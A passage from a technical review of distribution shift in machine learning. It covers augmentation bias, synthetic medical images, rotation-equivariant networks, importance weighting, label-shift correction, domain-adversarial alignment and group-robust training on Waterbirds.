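Newer network designs were less affected. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to improve accuracy for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) found the same pattern on smaller datasets. On pictures of clothing, accuracy for sandals peaked when cropping removed 36% of the image's height and width, while accuracy for coats began to fall at 10%. The vision transformer they tested was again more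 robust.

Part of the reported harm comes from how ImageNet labels its pictures. Many pictures show more than one object or fit more than one label, but the original test accepts only one answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored the networks with labels that accept every correct answer. Under the strongest cropping, 83 classes lost more than four percentage points of accuracy by the original labels, but only 37 did by the new ones, and none of those lost more than 11 points. Barn spiders seemed to lose accuracy by the original labels, but by the new labels their accuracy was highest with the strongest cropping.

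The remaining harm often involves two related classes. For example, a tight crop of a car may show only a wheel. A network trained on many such crops labelled "car" starts to classify pictures of wheels as cars, so its accuracy on wheels falls. The remedy is to crop cars less. An earlier attempt by Balestriero and colleagues failed because it weakened the augmentation for the classes that were losing accuracy, such as wheels. When Kirichenko and colleagues weakened it for the classes that the network was wrongly predicting, such as cars, accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5 points. They found similar problems with colour jitter and with methods that blend two pictures.

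### Generated training images

All the methods so far alter existing images. A generator can instead produce new ones, such as scans with more or larger lesions than any patient in the dataset has. Until recently most medical work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Newer diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps.

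Any generator learns from examples and can inherit their biases. Suppose that 95% of a hospital's X-rays of sick patients contain a particular marker. A generator that reproduces those X-rays faithfully will put the marker in about 95% of its own images of sick patients, so the marker will be as useful a shortcut for a classifier as before. Even a perfect generator would draw new samples from the same distribution P(x, y) as the training data, so it would reproduce the same patient characteristics and misleading correlations. To correct a mismatch between training and test data, a generator needs information from other data or from a developer who deliberately changes what it produces.

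The most encouraging medical result used both. In *Addressing the Generalizability of AI in Radiology*, Brugnara, Jayachandran Preetha and colleagues (2024) built a network that compares two brain MRI scans of a patient with multiple sclerosis and detects whether new lesions have appeared. They trained it on 3,083 examinations of 669 patients and tested it on 134 patients from another institution, which used different scanners and protocols. The review by Suleman and colleagues reports that GAN-generated images raised the network's external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933.

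| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 0.938 | 0.836 |
| Real and synthetic scans | 0.955 | 0.933 |

The synthetic scans made little difference at the original hospital but removed most of the drop at the new one. The gain at the new hospital was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The remaining gap between the two hospitals was not statistically significant, but 134 patients are too few to show that it had disappeared.

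The generator probably accounts for only part of the improvement. According to the team's model card, *Attention-based 3D CNN for detection of new MS FLAIR lesions* (2024), it converted real scans from OASIS-3, a separate collection, into the type of MRI that shows the lesions, with a chosen amount of disease. The synthetic scans therefore contained the anatomy of people who weren't in the original training set, so comparing training with and without them can't separate the benefit of the generated lesions from the benefit of the extra people.

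The result also covers only one task and one outside hospital. According to the model card, synthetic data may pass on the generator's biases. Suleman and colleagues rated the risk of bias from patient selection as unclear because the study included few details about patient sampling.

A smaller comparison suggests that generated images don't always justify the effort. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (Deviyani, 2022), an undergraduate project, compared two ways of balancing face photographs by age, gender and ethnicity: adding images generated by a GAN or adding geometrically altered copies. The GAN gave slightly better results for gender and ethnicity, but the copies did better for age. Training the GAN and generating the images took 40 to 50 hours, while making the copies took a few minutes.

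How realistic synthetic data look may be a poor guide to how much they help. García-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 public datasets of radiomics data, which are numerical measurements taken from scans rather than images. According to a summary by OC Academy, the data's quality scores correlated with the model's improvement on simulated external data, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared outputs of the same generator. A hospital therefore couldn't use such a score to choose the most useful batch of synthetic data, and would still have to test the resulting model on outside patients.

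### Building rotation symmetry into the network

Developers can also leave the training images alone and change the network so that rotation affects it in a predictable way. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, published in November 2026, did this with ConvNeXt. Their version, ConvNeXt-C4, applies each filter in four orientations and keeps the four sets of results. If R turns the image by 90 degrees, then

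f(R(x)) = P(f(x))

where f(x) is the network's internal representation and P only changes the order of the numbers in it. The network therefore doesn't have to learn separately what an object looks like on its side.

When both networks were trained from scratch on PCam, a set of tissue images, ConvNeXt-C4 was 2.25 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on Camelyon17. When both were trained on the full ImageNet training set, the ordinary network was 4.45 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet.

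The results on the original data show that it would be a mistake to conclude that rotation symmetry makes networks more robust to a change of hospital but less robust to a change of photographs. The table gives ConvNeXt-C4's lead, in percentage points, on validation images from the training source and on the outside test set for the three comparisons without pretraining.

| Training data and outside test | Lead on the training source | Lead on the outside test |
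|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets, tested on Tsinghua Dogs | 15.22 | 15.26 |
| PCam, tested on Camelyon17 | 1.85 | 2.25 |
| SUN397, tested on Places365 | 2.74 | 1.49 |

ConvNeXt-C4 was already better on familiar data, and most of its lead carried over to the shifted data. On Camelyon17 the lead grew by only 0.4 points. Rotation could hardly explain a larger change, since tissue has no natural top or bottom and slides from every hospital already appear in all orientations. Rotation symmetry also doesn't address differences in staining.

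The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry either, because the two networks differ in size. ConvNeXt-C4 has 8.4 million adjustable parameters and the ordinary network has 50.3 million, which may be too many for a small dataset. When Hölzl and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much smaller version of ConvNeXt, the average advantage of the symmetric design fell from 11.84 points to 4.80. The two networks were also trained with different learning rates, which control the size of the adjustments made during training.

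Hölzl and colleagues argue that the symmetric design still has a real benefit, because two versions of ConvNeXt-C4 with the same number of parameters differed by almost five points depending on whether the final layer received information about orientation. But that comparison tests how the network uses orientation, not whether it needs the symmetry.

The amount of training data explains the contrast between Camelyon17 and ImageNet-V2 better than the type of shift does. Across nine datasets, ConvNeXt-C4's advantage shrank by about ten points for every tenfold increase in training images. The fitted line reached zero at about 267,000 images, and ImageNet has more than a million. Pretraining on ImageNet also raised the ordinary network's accuracy on PCam from 83.18% to 90.37%, about four times the gain from building in the symmetry.

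## What can be corrected when data from the new setting are available?

The methods in the previous section prepare a model without data from the setting where it will be used. A hospital that wants to adopt a pneumonia detector usually has its own X-rays, though few with confirmed diagnoses. Three methods use such unlabelled data to adapt a model, and each depends on an assumption about what stays the same in the new setting.

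| Method | What it changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | How much each training example counts | The probability of each label for a given input |
| Label-shift correction | The predicted probabilities | The appearance of each class |
| Feature alignment | The model's internal representation | The link between the aligned features and the label |

The alternative is to label some of the new data. In the formulas below, p describes the training data and q the new setting.

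### Weighting the training examples

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed a correction for covariate shift. The average loss of a model f in the new setting is

Σ_x q(x) Σ_y q(y | x) L( f(x), y )

Under covariate shift, q(y | x) equals p(y | x). Making that substitution, then multiplying and dividing by p(x), gives

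Σ_x p(x) · [ q(x) / p(x) ] · Σ_y p(y | x) L( f(x), y )

The expected loss in the new setting equals the average over the training distribution of each example's loss multiplied by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the input x in the training data and the new setting. A developer can therefore use these weights to estimate the loss in the new setting from old labelled examples, and train the model to minimise that estimate.

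Suppose the training set has 900 examples of type A and 100 of type B, and the two types are equally common in the new setting. Each A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so both types contribute a total of 500. The cost is a noisier estimate, because half of it now depends on 100 examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

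If losses vary equally within both types, the weighted average of 1,000 examples is about as precise as an unweighted average of 360. With 990 examples of A and 10 of B, the effective sample size would be only about 40.

If the training set had no examples of B, the weight for B would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and the weighted loss would cover only type A. A model could then misclassify every B, half of all cases in the new setting, without changing the loss.

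Weighting matters most when the model is too simple to fit the whole relation between input and label. If a straight line approximates a curve, the weights determine which part of the curve it fits best. A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero whatever the weights are, so the weights have less influence on what it learns.

The weights are hard to obtain. The obvious approach is to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and divide, but this tends to work poorly because estimating a distribution is difficult when each input consists of many numbers, as an image does. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) explain this problem and estimate the ratio directly instead.

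Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in Name That Dataset. If it receives equal numbers of each and c(x) is the correct probability that x is new, then

q(x) / p(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, caution that this method is not guaranteed to produce correct weights. They add that a developer may prefer the bias of unweighted training to the noise of badly estimated weights.

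The problem can be severe with medical images. If the classifier were as accurate as the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals, c(x) would be close to zero for almost every training image. If it were 0.001 for most of them and 0.5 for one unusual image, that image would count about 1,000 times as much as most of the others.

Even a true covariate shift doesn't guarantee that a model can adapt. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which training points and new points alternate along a line, with all the training points labelled 0 and all the new points labelled 1. No point occurs in both sets, so their labels never conflict and the shift counts as a covariate shift. The two sets also cover almost the same stretch of the line, yet a threshold rule fitted to the training points gets nearly every new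 point wrong. The paper also shows that weighting can greatly reduce the error in one task and greatly increase it in another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

The example with the line is contrived, since similar images usually have the same label. But photographs and scans almost never repeat exactly, so applying covariate shift to them always requires also assuming that labels change smoothly between similar images.

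### Correcting for new class frequencies

Label shift is easier to correct because it involves a few class frequencies instead of a whole distribution of images. If each class looks the same in both settings, then q(x | y) = p(x | y), and Bayes' rule gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) q(y) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each class's value by the total over all classes. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

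Take the class frequencies of the retinal screening system described earlier, where diseased retinas made up 79% of the internal test images and 49% of the clinic images. If a model gives a photograph a 0.70 probability of disease, the correction works as follows:

1. Disease: 0.70 × 0.49/0.79 = 0.434
2. Normal: 0.30 × 0.51/0.21 = 0.729
3. Corrected probability of disease: 0.434 / (0.434 + 0.729) ≈ 0.37

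The photograph now counts as probably normal. With two classes, this correction has the same effect on decisions as raising the alarm threshold on the original score from 0.50 to about 0.80. It doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. The correction assumes that the original probabilities were accurate, meaning that about 70% of the training-setting photographs with a score of 0.70 showed disease.

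A clinic may not know its own disease rate, but it can estimate the rate from the model's predictions on unlabelled images. Suppose internal testing showed that a model flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of healthy ones (its specificity). At the new clinic, it flags 48% of patients. If π is the unknown disease rate, the flagged patients are 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy:

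0.48 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

The solution is π = 0.40, so simply counting the flagged patients would have overestimated the rate by eight points. Epidemiologists have used this kind of correction since the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues developed it for modern classifiers with any number of classes:

1. Split the labelled training data in half and train a classifier on one half.
2. On the other half, record how often the classifier predicts class i for an example of class j. These frequencies form a table C, the confusion matrix.
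3. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled data and record how often it predicts each class. These frequencies form a list b.
4. Solve C w = b for w, which contains the ratio q(y)/p(y) for each class.
5. Retrain the classifier with each example weighted by the ratio for its class, replacing any negative ratios with zero.

The classifier can be inaccurate as long as its predictions differ between the classes. With two classes, the estimate divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 in the example. If the sensitivity were 0.6 and the specificity 0.5, the divisor would be 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients would shift the estimated disease rate by ten percentage points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the model flags sick and healthy patients equally often, and the equation has no unique solution.

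Lipton and colleagues got accurate estimates on handwritten digits and better predictions on both digits and small photographs. They created the shifts by changing how often each class occurred, without changing what each class looked like, but in a real clinic both may change.

The retinal system shows how large the resulting error could be. It recognised 93% of normal retinas as normal in the internal test but only 57% in the clinic. If it flagged 90% of diseased retinas in both places, it would have flagged 66% of all the clinic's photographs, and the method would have estimated a disease rate of 71% when the true rate was 49%. Correcting the probabilities with that estimate would have removed only a small part of the excess alarms.

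Developers can partly check the assumption without new labels. If the assumption holds, the training inputs, reweighted by the estimated class ratios, should resemble the new inputs to within sampling error. A clear mismatch means that something other than the class frequencies has changed. Lipton and colleagues also recommend testing for a shift before correcting for one, because estimation error can make a classifier worse when no shift has occurred.

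### When the two corrections disagree

Weighting and label-shift correction can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose only input is whether a patient has a cough. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and coughs affect 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. Then 26% of all patients cough, and 31% of those have pneumonia. The next winter, 38% of patients cough.

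| | If the shift is a covariate shift | If the shift is a label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Coughing patients who have pneumonia | 31% | 63% |
| All patients who have pneumonia | 13% | 30% |

The rise in coughing could be a covariate shift caused by a winter with more smoke in the air, if coughs from smoke were as likely as other coughs to come with pneumonia. It could also be a label shift caused by an epidemic. Both explain the rise exactly, so no analysis of the unlabelled data can show which occurred. With more inputs, the two assumptions would usually lead to different predictions about the unlabelled data, but they might still be hard to tell apart.

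The choice therefore depends on how the data arose. Label shift is usually the more natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the label. Neither correction works if P(y | x) changes for some other reason, as it did when the income model moved from California to Puerto Rico.

### Training features to look alike

Feature alignment tries to remove the difference between the settings inside the network. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide a network into three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses those numbers to classify the image, and a domain classifier uses them to guess which setting the image came from. Training repeats these steps:

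1. Pick a batch in which half the images are labelled ones from the old setting and half are unlabelled ones from the new setting.
2. Compute the label predictor's loss on the old images and the domain classifier's loss on all of them.
3. Adjust the label predictor and the domain classifier so that each lowers its own loss.
4. Adjust the feature extractor to lower the label loss but raise the domain loss.

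The last step changes the extractor's parameters θ by

θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_label/∂θ − γ ∂L_domain/∂θ )

where μ is the size of the step and γ sets the strength of the alignment. Each derivative shows how the loss responds to a small change in θ. Ordinary training would add the two derivatives, and the minus sign instead pushes the extractor towards features that make the domain classifier fail. Ganin and colleagues raise γ gradually from 0 to 1, because the domain classifier is unreliable at first.

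If the method works, a scanner's contrast should disappear from the features, while signs of disease should remain because predicting the label requires them. The table gives the accuracy of small networks of that time in the new setting. The last column is for networks trained on labelled data from the new setting.

| Old setting | New setting | No adaptation | Aligned features | Trained on new labels |
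|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digits blended into colour photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-generated numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Photographed house numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs | Photographed traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

Alignment closed about 40% to 80% of the gap without any new labels. But it failed in the reverse of the third task. A network trained on handwritten digits got about 25% of house numbers right, and alignment didn't improve on that. Alignment also barely helped in classifying reviews of one type of product as favourable or unfavourable after training on reviews of another. Averaged over 12 pairs of product types, accuracy was 76.3% with alignment and 76.1% without it.

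### The Ben-David bound

The method comes from a theory that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) set out in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They proved a limit on the error of a classifier h in a new setting, for tasks with two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 √( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

The terms are as follows:

- ε_old(h) is the classifier's error rate in the old setting, which developers can measure with the labels they have.
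- ½ d̂ measures how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers of the type in use, and find how often they disagree on the old inputs and on the new ones. The term is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces, and it requires no labels.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error in d̂, given m unlabelled inputs from each setting. V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible this type of classifier is.
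- λ is the lowest total of the two error rates, old plus new, that any single classifier of this type can achieve. Measuring it requires labels from the new setting.

If the old error is 5%, the largest gap is 10 points, λ is 4% and sampling error is negligible, the new error can be at most 19%.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the new setting is at most ½ d higher than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ d gives the bound, apart from sampling error.

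The bound is too loose to predict error rates in most applications. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on product reviews, using classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had too little data for meaningful numerical bounds. The theory was still useful for comparing settings, since training on more distant product types led to higher error.

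### How alignment can raise the error

Feature alignment reduces the first two terms of the bound, but it can increase λ, which depends on how well a classifier can perform using the aligned features.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is a single number. Old inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are labelled positive if they are above −0.5. New inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are labelled positive if they are below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" labels every input correctly in both settings, so λ is zero.

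Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But the old positives are above 0.5 and the new positives are below it. Any classifier that labels a feature value correctly in one setting labels it incorrectly in the other. Its error rates in the two settings therefore always add up to 100%, so a classifier with no errors in the old setting is wrong on every input in the new one.

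Alignment also causes errors whenever the class frequencies differ. Suppose 50% of cases are positive in the old setting and 80% in the new one. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, the model must predict "positive" at the same rate r in both. When a model's rate of positive predictions differs from the true rate, at least that share of its predictions must be wrong, so

old error + new error ≥ |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.8| ≥ 0.3

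No classifier can avoid this. In the pneumonia example, with disease rates of 30% and 3%, a perfectly aligned network that made no errors at the first hospital would have an error rate of at least 27% at the second. Labeling every patient there healthy would give an error rate of 3%.

Zhao and colleagues prove a related lower bound on the total error that also covers imperfect alignment. For perfectly aligned features and class shares of 50% and 80%, their bound is only about 0.04, so the calculation above gives a much stronger bound in this case.

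They also trained aligned networks on three collections of digits. Accuracy in the new setting rose quickly during the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training data kept rising. They attribute the fall to differences in how common each digit was, and saw the same pattern in datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. Ordinary overfitting may also have contributed. Ganin and colleagues saw a similar but slight decline on photographs of office objects, which was much larger when they switched alignment off.

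In either case, the developer has to decide when to stop training without labels that would show the peak. Ganin and colleagues suggest an indirect test for such choices. The adapted network labels the new data. A second network learns from those labels and adapts back to the old setting, where the developer checks its predictions against the true labels. The test can miss errors that cancel out. In the example with a single number, if both networks used the reversed features, the first would get every new label wrong, and the second would reverse the labels again and score perfectly.

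### Labelling some of the new data

Labels from the new setting can show which kind of shift has occurred. In the cough example, diagnosing 50 coughing patients would almost certainly be enough to tell, because about 16 would have pneumonia under one explanation and about 32 under the other. Labels are also the only one of these remedies that can correct for an arbitrary concept shift, such as a hospital using a different standard to diagnose pneumonia.

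In Ganin and colleagues' four comparisons, training on labelled data from the new setting beat alignment by 1 to 26 percentage points. Those networks had plentiful labels, so the results don't show how many are enough. In another experiment, the team had only 430 labelled photographs of traffic signs, ten of each type. They got the best results by combining these with 100,000 computer-generated signs and about 31,000 unlabelled photographs, which suggests that a few labels can complement alignment.

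Ben-David and colleagues examined how to combine a few new labels with many old ones. They train a classifier to minimise

α × (error on new labelled data) + (1 − α) × (error on old labelled data)

Raising α gives more weight to the small but relevant sample and less to the large but less relevant one. According to the theory, the old data stop helping once there are about V/A² new labels, where A is the combined distance between the settings (½ d̂, its sampling error and λ). With V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble the product reviews, that is about 3,130 labels. Halving the distance would quadruple the number to about 12,500. These figures come from minimising an approximate upper bound, not from measuring when old reviews stopped helping. In the experiments, though, the α calculated from the theory did give low error.

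Today developers often start from a model that someone else has already trained and continue training it on labelled examples from the new setting, which is known as fine-tuning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list it among the main ways to adapt large general-purpose models, alongside giving a model examples or retrieved documents with each request. (Adaptation during use is covered in a later section.)

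Pretraining on old data can help even when they look very different from the new data. In Hölzl and colleagues' 2026 experiments, pretraining on ImageNet photographs raised accuracy on tissue images by about seven points. This comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning works better than weighting or alignment, because the networks with and without pretraining both used labels from the new task.

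Labelling random cases is inefficient when a disease is rare. Suppose the second hospital has 1,000 X-rays, 30 of them from patients with pneumonia, and experts can diagnose only 200 of them. A random sample of 200 would contain about six sick patients. If the detector flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, it flags 124 X-rays, 27 of them from sick patients. The hospital could label all 124 and spend the other 76 labels on a random sample of the remaining 876.

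The selected X-rays would overrepresent sick patients, but importance weighting can correct for that. Each flagged X-ray gets a weight of 1, and each labelled X-ray that was not flagged gets a weight of 876/76, or about 11.5. The weights are known exactly because the hospital chose the sampling rule, and P(y | x) stays the same because the rule depends only on the image. The method is weakest at estimating how many sick patients the detector misses. Only three of the 876 unflagged X-rays come from sick patients, so the 76 labelled ones will probably include none of them.

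## What can training do when the new setting is unknown?

The corrections in the previous section all need data from the new setting. A company that sells a pneumonia detector to hundreds of hospitals can't collect X-rays from each one in advance. But it knows, for example, which hospital supplied each training X-ray and which cues are likely to mislead the detector. Several training methods use this knowledge, and researchers have compared many of them on the same artificial set of bird pictures.

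### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Bird type and background together define four groups of training images:

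| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

Some papers assign these counts to the wrong groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both list the 56 images as landbirds on water. But the dataset's creators describe the smallest group as waterbirds on land, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, which matches only the table above (1,113 of 4,795).

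On Waterbirds, a model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. It would get all 240 images wrong where the bird and background don't match. The test set therefore shows each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, and researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model does worst. The background-only model would score zero on this measure. Researchers usually calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so the average describes performance on the training mix.

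Real networks use both the bird and the background. In *Just Train Twice*, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, which obscures the much lower accuracy on the last two groups. Newer models can have the same weakness. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several open models that answer questions about images whether each picture showed a waterbird, and the background significantly affected every model's accuracy.

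### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of minimising the average loss over all images, it looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over groups g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Suppose the new setting contains the same four groups in unknown proportions q₁ to q₄. The average loss there is Σ q_g L_g(θ), which can't exceed the largest of the four group losses. Lowering the largest loss therefore protects the model against every possible mix of these groups. It offers no such protection against a group that doesn't occur in training, such as waterbirds in a desert.

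The training procedure gives each group a weight q_g and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, and an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × the example's loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to lower the example's loss, with a step proportional to q_g.

Suppose the loss is 2 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on the other three groups, and η is 0.01. If these losses didn't change, 100 draws from each group would raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 25% to 69%. In practice, as the group gets more weight in training, its loss falls and the weights shift again.

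This procedure does little for a large network trained in the standard way. It can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and the largest loss gives no useful signal. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% when classifying hair colour. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

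Sagawa and colleagues solved this with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. For Waterbirds, they increased the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000-fold. The network then had to make some mistakes in training, and the objective determined which examples it got wrong. With ordinary training, the mistakes were concentrated in the small groups and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Stopping after a single pass through the data had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracy of 6.7% for ordinary training and 86.0% for group DRO.

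Overfitting was still worse for small groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to testing for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. The team therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, the value they chose, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search of training settings raised it to 91.4%. Ordinary training reached 63.7% in the same search, though its average accuracy was higher, at 97.0% compared with 93.5%.

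### Balancing the groups

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simpler methods work as well. One of their methods discards images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 in total. That is less than 5% of the training set, but the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for every method. On Waterbirds, discarding images achieved a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% and group DRO 87.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Each pass through the data took about an eighth as long with discarding as with group DRO. Ordinary training reached 85.5%, almost 22 points more than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison. Both teams used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so group DRO's original advantage probably came largely from how thoroughly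 each team had tuned ordinary training.

The same thing happened to a method that doesn't need group labels for training. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with each of those images repeated, 100 times for Waterbirds. The briefly trained network is expected to rely on the background, so its mistakes should mostly be birds on mismatched backgrounds, and they did include 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. The paper reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, a gain of 14 points over ordinary training. In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the method scored 85.6%, within 0.1 points of ordinary training.

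Discarding majority images can work better than counting rare ones more heavily because, as with importance weighting, the weights have little influence on a network that fits every training image. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that discarding worked in very large networks where heavier weights failed. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues saw the same pattern across four datasets. With weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for heavier weights and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for discarding.

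Group DRO did have a clear advantage on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. It scored 78.0%, compared with 68.9% for balancing the data by discarding examples. Only about 7% of the pairs contain such a word, so balancing discards most of the data to remove a cue that matters in few cases. The team gives roughly this explanation.

Accuracy can depend on which images are kept as well as how many come from each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected small training subsets of Waterbirds with fixed numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with the easy examples of each group and 52.2% with the difficult ones. In *Just Train Twice*, replacing each repeated image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a point. The two results don't conflict, because a random replacement leaves the typical difficulty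 of the images about the same.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues left most of the network alone. The last layer combines the network's features into a prediction by a weighted sum. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

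On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The balanced images came from the validation set, which developers normally use only to choose between models, so the 4,795 training images needed no group labels.

The table compares the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reported in the original papers with that reported in the study that tuned all methods equally. The original figure for ordinary training is Sagawa and colleagues' baseline.

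| Method | What it uses group labels for | Original paper | Equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Choosing settings | 63.7% | 85.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| Discarding images | Training and choosing settings | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the last layer and choosing settings | 92.9% | Not tested |

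Last-layer retraining had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the validation images, which the other methods used only to choose settings. The validation set has 1,199 images and shows each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds. If waterbirds are as common there as in training, it contains about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that developers who have such images should use them to improve the model as well as to choose settings.

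Their result implies that the network had learned to recognise the birds but was giving too much weight to the background. They checked this by showing ordinarily trained networks the test birds on plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network whose training images all had matching backgrounds. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the misleading backgrounds had hardly harmed what the other networks learned about birds.

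These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so the useful features may have come from that pretraining. The team therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two cues. The top half showed an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a harder one, such as a car or a truck. The easy cue matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 95% and 99%, a new last layer could recover the harder cue almost as well as a network trained on that cue alone. At 100%, recovery was poor when the harder cue was a car or a truck.

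Retraining only the last layer also can't add features that the network lacks. On Geirhos and colleagues' images with conflicting shape and texture, fitting a new last layer to repainted photographs raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 81%.

The method also fails if the developer has no mismatched images for the last step. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) addresses this case with an extra stage of pretraining that makes a network's features insensitive to the background. The network's worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird had a matching background. But the developer in effect has to know in advance that the background is the misleading cue.

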